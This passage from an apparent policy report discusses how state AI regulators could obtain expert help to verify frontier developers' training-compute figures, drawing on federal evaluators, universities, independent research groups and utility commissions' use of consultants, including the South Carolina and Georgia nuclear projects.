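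The platform would help most with the definitions if DIGIT first used its rulemaking power to collect compute figures. California's Department of Technology can't require these figures, but it could learn from New York how many models fell just below the threshold. The department would have to promise to keep the figures confidential and explain its recommendation to the Legislature without publishing them.

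### Federal agencies, universities and independent evaluators

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. A state can use whatever the center publishes, such as its comparisons of Chinese and American models, for free. The state has no right to the confidential results, and a developer might stop cooperating if the center passed them to a state that could fine it.

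Relying on the center is also politically risky. President Trump told its parent department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and the administration can change the center's priorities. It did so in 2025, when it removed "safety" from the center's original name, the AI Safety Institute.

The draft federal framework that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would give the center a larger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the center would license independent verification organizations and set their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire one of these organizations twice a year and give it unredacted materials. States could then rely on federally licensed auditors instead of vetting their own, except that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years.

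Academics led the California working group that advised Newsom and finished its report in about nine months. A state university could lend a researcher to the Department of Technology for a year at an academic salary, which would avoid the state pay scale. Researchers can track training efficiency from published work, and as public employees they could sign confidentiality agreements to see unpublished details. But many researchers take grants or free computing power from AI companies, so the state would have to ask about those ties.

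Independent research groups supply much of what is publicly known about training compute. Epoch AI publishes estimates for hundreds of models, which officials can download for free. But outside estimates can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed, and research groups may have financial ties to developers. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open about the funding.

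METR's review of Anthropic's internal data is a better guide to what a state might ask for, but METR needed Anthropic's consent. A state that wanted the same review of every developer each year would need a law giving evaluators access, because a company with something to hide could otherwise refuse.

### Hiring consultants: lessons from utility commissions

Utility commissions routinely hire consultants. In a rate case, a main dispute is how much profit the utility's shareholders should earn. If they have invested $2 billion, each percentage point is worth $20 million a year. The utility's expert might recommend 10.75 percent, a consultant for the commission's staff 9 percent, and the consumer advocate's expert 8.75 percent. Each files written testimony, answers the others' questions and faces cross-examination. The commissioners, who are rarely economists, then choose a figure and explain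 their choice.

The procedure lets non-experts judge between experts. It works less well if only one side can afford an expert, or if all the experts get most of their income from the same industry.

New York's commission can also order an audit of how a large utility is run, choose the auditor, and make the utility pay. A state AI office could audit compute figures the same way. This would be closer to the Gujarat experiment than Illinois's audits are, because the company wouldn't choose its auditor.

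A nuclear project in South Carolina shows why it matters whom the expert works for. In 2015, the utilities building two reactors there hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project, which was late and over budget. Bechtel found that the reactors would take years longer than planned, but the utilities kept its report from the public and from the state utility commission, which approved a larger budget in November 2016. The utilities abandoned the reactors in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and the governor released the report that September.

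In Georgia, the commission's staff had its own construction monitor, a nuclear engineer named William Jacobs, who testified regularly about delays and costs. In 2017 the staff and its consultants concluded that finishing the reactors was no longer economic on the terms the utility proposed, but the commissioners voted unanimously to continue. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Unlike South Carolina's commissioners, who never saw the advice they needed, Georgia's had good advice and could explain in public why they rejected it.

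Consultants cost more per day than staff. At $3,000 a day, a 300-day review of the compute threshold would cost $900,000, or $112,500 each if split among eight developers. DIGIT's proposed budget could cover that. In California, the review would cost more than the two posts at the emergency office, and there is no fee on developers to pay for it.

The state also loses a consultant's knowledge when the contract ends. It can limit this loss by requiring the firm to hand over its data and calculations in a form that staff can rerun. One staff engineer could then repeat the review the following year with new figures, and would notice if that year's consultant had changed an assumption without saying so.
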